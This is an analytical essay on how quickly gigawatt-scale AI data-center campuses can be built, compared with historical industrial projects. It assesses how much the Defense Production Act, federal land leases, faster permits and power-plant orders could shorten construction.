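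Some analysts expect SpaceX to get around these limits. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that the company has 3.6 GW under construction and plans about 13 GW for 2027, which the analysts think is possible. If gas turbines supplied all 13 GW, SpaceX would need more than the 12 GW that GE Vernova would ship to all its customers in a year at 3 GW a quarter. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has been too optimistic before. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, it suggested that Colossus 2 could go from 200 MW to a gigawatt in three months. The site took up to eight months.

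### Faster than Portsmouth, with a seventh of the workers

| Project | MW | Clock | Months | MW a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,320 | Land clearing to 1 GW or more | 15½ | 2.8 |
| New Carlisle | 1,092 | Land clearing to 1 GW or more | 25½ | 1.4 |
| Abilene | 1,176 | Land clearing to full output | 29 | 1.3 |
| Portsmouth | 1,800 | Ground-breaking to full operation | 40 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
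| K-25 power house | 238 | Ground-breaking to eight large generators | 18 | 0.4 |
| Plaquemines | 1,240 | Investment decision to all trains running | 43 | 0.9 at most |

AI campuses open their first buildings sooner after ground-breaking than Portsmouth began production. The three gigawatt campuses took 7½ to 16½ months, and Portsmouth took 21 to 25. The campuses also reach 1 GW sooner. Under its power contract, Portsmouth's demand was to pass that level by December 1955, about 36 months after ground-breaking, and even Abilene reached it seven months faster.

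In megawatts a day, though, New Carlisle and Abilene are about level with Portsmouth. Only Colossus 2 is clearly faster, and it is still slower than each of Egypt's gas plants, at 4 MW a day. Rated capacity also somewhat overstates how much power the AI campuses use, because AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. Abilene would draw between 710 and 940 MW on average, whereas Portsmouth's diffusion stages ran around the clock at a steady load.

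The AI builders have an easier job in one respect, since none of them had to invent anything like K-25's barrier or discover xenon poisoning when a reactor shut down. They also do much less of the work on site. Abilene had about 3,000 workers in July 2025, according to Epoch AI, while Portsmouth peaked at 22,500. If Abilene averaged 3,000 workers over all 29 months, each working 2,000 hours a year, the total was about 12,000 hours per megawatt, roughly a third of Portsmouth's figure.

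Much of the work of building an AI campus takes place in factories. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene cost $31.2 billion. Portsmouth cost $750 million, or roughly $9 billion in today's money, excluding its power stations. Per megawatt, Abilene cost about five times as much, mostly because of its servers and networking. A campus's official build time mostly excludes the months suppliers spend making chips, turbines and transformers, unless a delivery is late.

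## What emergency powers could shorten

xAI, Amazon and Crusoe each built about a gigawatt without emergency powers. A government that wanted more campuses sooner could put AI developers ahead of other customers for transformers, lease them federal land, shorten their environmental reviews and order old power plants to keep running. The US government has used versions of most of these tools since January 2025, so there is now some evidence to compare with the forecasts.

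### The case for a large gain

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should mobilize its industry for AI. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he projected that the largest AI training site would need about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. His figure for 2026 was about right.

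He thought natural gas could supply even the 100 GW site. He estimated that this would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months. His own figures for gas per well and for efficient power stations imply closer to 1,450 wells, or a year of drilling, but the difference hardly affects his argument. He expected turbines to be the harder part, though still "doable" for about $100 billion. He considered the other barriers "entirely self-made" and wanted exemptions from environmental review and federal help with land and transmission routes.

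He seems to have been right about the gas and too hopeful about the turbines, since GE Vernova is now scheduling deliveries for 2031.

Berg and Ho made a more detailed estimate in July 2025. They imagined a project started by the government that pools private companies' AI chips and spends as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. They concluded that by the end of 2027 it could train a model using 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, about 500 times as many as any model had used until then. That would be about two years ahead of the existing trend.

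They estimated the computing power in two ways. The first starts from a budget:

1. Apollo's peak share of GDP, 0.8 percent, is now about $244 billion a year. The Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent is about $122 billion.
2. Three years at the Apollo rate is $732 billion. About 80 percent of that, or $586 billion, goes on hardware.
3. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 22 billion calculations a second per dollar, and they expected newer chips to improve on that by 30 percent a year.
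4. The chips run for 100 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed, in a number format that doubles the speed. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations.

The second estimate extends the trend in Nvidia's American sales, under which the country would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days. The headline figure lies between the two estimates.

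They estimated that 27 million H100s at one site would need 7.4 GW, and suggested two ways to get it. The government could use priority orders to claim most of the 8.8 GW of new gas plants that companies already planned to open in 2027. Or it could expand the campus at Abilene, or another at Homer City in Pennsylvania, with power from nearby plants. They took the existing plans at Abilene to be 3.4 GW, so the remaining 4 GW would be about 2.6 percent of Texas's generating capacity.

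### Is 7.4 GW enough?

The power estimate looks too low. Berg and Ho list their assumptions without showing each step, but the calculation probably went like this:

1. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, so 27 million chips draw about 34 GW.
2. Cooling and other overheads add 10 percent, for a total of 38 GW.
3. Chips become 40 percent more efficient each year. If the average chip is two years newer than the H100 server, the total falls to about 19 GW.
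4. Multiplying by the 40 percent utilization gives 7.7 GW, close to their answer.

Step 4 is the problem. Utilization here is the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic that the software uses. A chip at 40 percent utilization still draws most of its rated power, because it uses much of that power to move data. Without step 4, the site needs about 19 GW.

The budget points the same way. At Epoch AI's $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, $586 billion would fill about 22 GW.

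This weakens the forecast but does not refute it. A 7.4 GW site could still run about 40 percent of the planned chips, which would mean a model roughly 200 times larger than the previous record, rather than 500 times.

Building even 7.4 GW at one site between July 2025 and the end of 2027 would have required adding about 8 MW a day. That is twice the rate at each of Egypt's gas plants and almost three times the rate at Colossus 2, which had about 1,320 MW after 15½ months, or 2.8 MW a day.

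Berg and Ho themselves give several reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan might prompt such a project and also cut off its chips. Developers need time for smaller experiments before they risk a huge training run, and money can't shorten all of them. A surge in demand would raise chip prices. Berg and Ho also deliberately leave out politics by assuming ample support.

They estimate that pooling existing chips under one organization, which requires no construction, would multiply the computing power of the largest project four or five times and bring progress forward by about a year. If they are right, half of the two-year gain comes from taking over data centers that companies would have built anyway.

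### The forecast so far

No government had pooled the companies' chips by December 2026, so the forecast hasn't been tested directly. But the largest campus, Colossus 2, had reached only about 1.3 GW. To get a single site from there to 7.4 GW by the end of 2027, builders would have to add about 15 MW a day for 13 months. France averaged nearly 14 MW a day across the whole country during its busiest decade of reactor building.

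Money has been easier to find than Berg and Ho's comparison with Apollo suggests. Private investors plan to put more than $100 billion into one campus at Paducah, close to the $122 billion that would match the Manhattan Project's peak year.

Taking power from nearby plants also looks harder than they assumed. They say the Defense Production Act of 1950, the main American law for directing industry in an emergency, lets the government requisition the means of generating energy, but the Act's power to requisition property lapsed on 30 June 1953 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The government could still try to redirect electricity through priority orders or buy out existing customers. Aschenbrenner wondered whether technology companies would start buying aluminum smelters for their power contracts.

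The power would also have to reach the site. Berg and Ho note that the 2.2 GW Comanche Peak nuclear plant is only 128 miles by road from Abilene, but the transmission lines would need spare capacity to carry its output. Abilene's 1 GW substation took 20 to 26 months from the start of land clearing.

### The case for a small gain

Skeptics of emergency powers tend to address one part of the problem each, but their points together make a strong case. A priority order changes who gets the next transformer without increasing the number the factory makes. The best private builders already hurry, because idle chips cost them so much that they pay for overtime, small turbines and fabric buildings. The government could save time in 1940 by making manufacturers hurry, but it would save less that way at Colossus 2.

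Berg and Ho argue that the most advanced chips come largely from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and that an American priority order can't make those factories produce more, especially during a blockade. Aschenbrenner thought chips would be a smaller constraint than power, but he also expected shortages of the specialized memory and packaging that AI chips need.

Labor may be even harder to redirect. The Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts from its priority orders, so the government can't requisition the time of electricians or pipe fitters. Hanford had the highest priority in the country and still had to borrow 322 electricians and linemen for 90 days at a time.

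Most public doubts about the Act itself concern money. Jean Su of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, told Utility Dive in April 2026 that only about $323 million remained for the fiscal year. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer group, predicted that support for coal, oil and gas exports would crowd out spending on grid equipment. Both groups oppose the administration's energy policy. But Spencer Pederson, whose trade association represents the equipment manufacturers and welcomed the policy, also said the main question was how much money would be available. He said the backlog for distribution transformers, the smaller kind that serve local networks, was a year or more, about twice the usual wait.

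The argument that emergency powers would save little time is most convincing for a large program. It is weaker for a single campus, which can take equipment from hundreds of other customers, and most developers are slower than xAI, so they have more time to save. The argument also barely addresses the period before ground-breaking, when a developer may be waiting for a permit and has no construction crews to speed up.

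### What the law allows

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the government can require a company to accept an order and fill it ahead of others, much as the Manhattan Project's directives did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The government has interpreted "national defense" broadly, using the Act for vaccines and medical supplies during the pandemic.

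Title III lets the government lend money, guarantee loans, subsidize production and promise to buy a factory's output. Promises to buy, like the Defense Plant Corporation's pool orders for machine tools, are probably the most useful of these for transformers.

In 2026 President Trump prepared both parts for use. In March he gave the Energy Department authority to use Title I for energy needs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. In April he issued five findings under Title III. One of them, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), covers transformers, circuit breakers, substations and the special steel used in transformers. It waives most of the section's conditions, apparently including the requirement for an act of Congress when purchases and subsidies for one shortage exceed $50 million.

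But a finding is only a first step. President Biden issued a similar one for transformers in June 2022, and almost four years later President Trump still described American capacity to make grid equipment as dangerously limited in his own finding.

The Act is also not dependable enough for a long construction program. Most of its powers lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and Congress then extended them only to the end of September 2026. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend them to 2031. The bill would also limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, though Trump had already declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office.

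Other laws cover land, reviews and power:

- **Environmental review:** The National Environmental Policy Act makes federal agencies study the effects of their decisions. A president can speed up or narrow these reviews, and in 2025 Trump ordered faster federal permits for data centers. This helps most with federal land, pipelines and long transmission lines. A campus on private land may need few federal permits, and the president can't waive a county's zoning rules. Germany's 2022 law went further because parliament changed the rules themselves.
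- **Federal land:** The government can lease its own sites without buying out residents, and some old weapons sites already have transmission lines and water supplies.
- **Orders to power plants:** Under the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order a plant to run during an emergency. In May 2025 the department used this power to keep the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open just before it was due to close. Such orders preserve existing capacity for everyone on the grid. They add no new capacity and don't reserve any for a particular campus.

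### Where the money went

Congress provided $1 billion for the Defense Production Act in July 2025, and the Energy Department has used much of it for coal. The awards below come from Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

| Project | Maximum award |
|---|---|
| Upgrades at 13 coal power plants | $425 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | $75 million |
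| Transmission in Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million |
| Gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |

That is $592 million in all, with about 8 percent going to transmission. An oil refinery in Texas was also due to receive support, but the administration hadn't announced an amount. None of these projects is a transformer factory or an AI campus, so Slocum's prediction has held up well so far. The coal plants could still help data centers by keeping more power on the grid.

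The transmission project should add about 290 MW of capacity in two years. That is roughly what two of Abilene's eight buildings draw.

A separate program is larger and closer to what AI developers need. In September 2026 the Energy Department announced nearly $2 billion for 31 projects in 26 states, most of it to get more capacity out of existing power lines (Daly, 2026, *The Energy Department to spend nearly $2 billion to squeeze more power*). The money came from an older infrastructure grant that is now running out (Boudreau, 2026, *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*). Upgrading a line avoids the long dispute over a new route, so it may be the quickest way for a government to add grid power, but the projects are too recent to have had much effect.

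No AI campus appears to have received a Title I priority order, so the strongest tool for shortening the wait for transformers remains untested on data centers.

### AI campuses on old weapons sites

The use of federal land has been better tested. In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites as suitable for fast data-center construction, and it then invited companies to develop four of them, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The four were Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, a former plutonium and tritium complex in South Carolina. The department later added Portsmouth.

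| Site | Plan | Progress by late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paducah | 1.8 GW campus with 2 GW of gas generation | Developer chosen in July, lease unfinished |
| Portsmouth | AI campus | Announced in March, lease unfinished |
| Savannah River | 1 GW campus with 2 GW of generation | Developer chosen for lease talks in July |
| Oak Ridge | Two plots, 245 acres in total | Proposals turned down for now |

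The Department of Energy asked for offers at Paducah in November 2025 and announced its partners eight months later. The investment firm Brookfield will build the campus, and the energy company NextEra will build the gas plant and up to 2.6 GW of batteries, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The department expects construction to finish in 2031, more than five years after it asked for offers.

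The Atomic Energy Commission was quicker on the same site, finishing its uranium plant within 51 months of approving the location. The comparison is a little unfair, because Brookfield may open its first halls long before 2031. The commission already had the money, the technology and a reason to hurry, and unlike the new project, it didn't need state regulators to approve its power contract.

The campus planned at Savannah River would run on gas first and on advanced reactors later. The Department of Energy took 15 months from listing sites to choosing Amentum, an engineering contractor, for lease negotiations there. xAI took Colossus 2 from land clearing to 1 GW in about the same time.

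Oak Ridge has made the least progress. One of its two plots included 83 acres of the former K-25 site, now part of a national historical park. The department asked for proposals in October 2025 and received some by its December deadline, but by August 2026 it had decided to concentrate on Portsmouth and Paducah, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A spokesman gave no other reason and said the department hadn't ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge. The two surrounding counties were introducing two-year bans on new data centers, but these don't apply within the city of Oak Ridge.

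Federal land hasn't yet produced a faster campus. It gives a developer space and often a good grid connection, but the government has to run a competition and negotiate a lease, and at some sites it must also work around a cleanup. At Paducah, the cleanup will last until about 2065, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). A private developer that already owns land would probably lose time by moving to a federal site.

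### An illustrative estimate for one campus

The estimate below is illustrative and uses round numbers based on the campuses of 2024 to 2026. It starts with a well-prepared developer that takes 24 months from ground-breaking to 1 GW.

- **Buildings:** Each takes 16 months, with six for the shell, six for power and cooling equipment, three for chips and one for testing. Crews start the last building in month 8.
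- **Power:** The last large transformers arrive in month 18. Crews need four more months to finish the substation and two to test the last halls at full power. The local grid has a gigawatt to spare.
- **Chips:** The last ones arrive in month 20, when the last building is ready for them.

All three chains end in month 24. If a priority order brought the transformers eight months early, the campus would not be finished any sooner, because the last building and the chips to fill it would still not be ready until month 24. To finish sooner, the government and the developer have to shorten all three chains.

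Priority orders can speed up delivery of the transformers, and perhaps of the chips if the government redirects some that other American companies have ordered. Constructing the buildings faster takes money and workers. With more workers, crews can start the last building sooner, and with a second shift they might finish it in 14 months.

| | Ordinary | Emergency, cautious | Emergency, optimistic |
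|---|---|---|---|
| Crews start the last building | Month 8 | Month 4 | Month 2 |
| Time to complete it | 16 months | 16 months | 14 months |
| Last transformers arrive | Month 18 | Month 14 | Month 10 |
| Last chips arrive | Month 20 | Month 16 | Month 12 |
| Campus reaches 1 GW | Month 24 | Month 20 | Month 16 |

One favored campus would therefore take about 16 to 20 months, which is four to eight months faster. Even the optimistic case is no faster than Colossus 2, which took 15½ months. Faster permits and federal land would not shorten this schedule, because the developer had its site and permits before the schedule began. Orders to keep old power plants open would not shorten it either, though they might be why the grid has a gigawatt to spare.

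The powers would help an unprepared developer much more. Suppose it orders its transformers on the day it decides to build, and they take three years to arrive, as they now do for some American buyers. Finishing the substation and testing the halls takes another six months, so the developer reaches 1 GW 42 months after the decision. An emergency program might settle the land and permits in three to six months and then build in 16 to 20, for a total of 19 to 26 months. That would save 16 to 23 months, but only if priority orders get the transformers delivered 13 to 20 months after the decision.

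### Twenty campuses at once

Twenty campuses waiting for the same equipment can move ahead of other customers but not ahead of one another, so the time saved depends on how much equipment those other customers can give up.

Suppose factories make enough transformers each month for four gigawatt campuses, and half of that output was already going to these twenty campuses. Deliveries would run for ten months, from month 9 to month 18.

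1. If the government gives the twenty campuses everything the factories make, deliveries take five months and end in month 13. The last campus has full power in month 19.
2. If other customers can give up only a quarter of their share, deliveries take eight months and end in month 16. The last campus has full power in month 22.

The builders would then probably run short of workers. Abilene had about 3,000 in July 2025, so twenty similar sites would need about 60,000, a third more than Hanford's peak, and doubling the crews would take 120,000. If the contractors can find enough people to start the last buildings three months earlier, and the chips also arrive three months earlier, the last campus reaches 1 GW in month 21; otherwise it does so in month 24.

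Twenty campuses would therefore take about 21 to 24 months, and emergency powers would save at most three months. Guaranteed orders for new transformer factories would mostly come too late for these campuses, but they could help the next twenty.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the grid could spare 20 GW. If the campuses needed gas turbines instead, GE Vernova would take 20 months to ship them at 3 GW a quarter, even if it sent nothing to anyone else. If the last ones took six months to install and connect, the final campus would reach 1 GW in month 26 at the earliest. Turbines from Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi could shorten that, but the US has little power to enforce a priority order on factories in Germany and Japan. A developer whose turbines weren't due until 2031 would still save years. The utilities and other AI companies ahead of it in the queue would have to wait longer.
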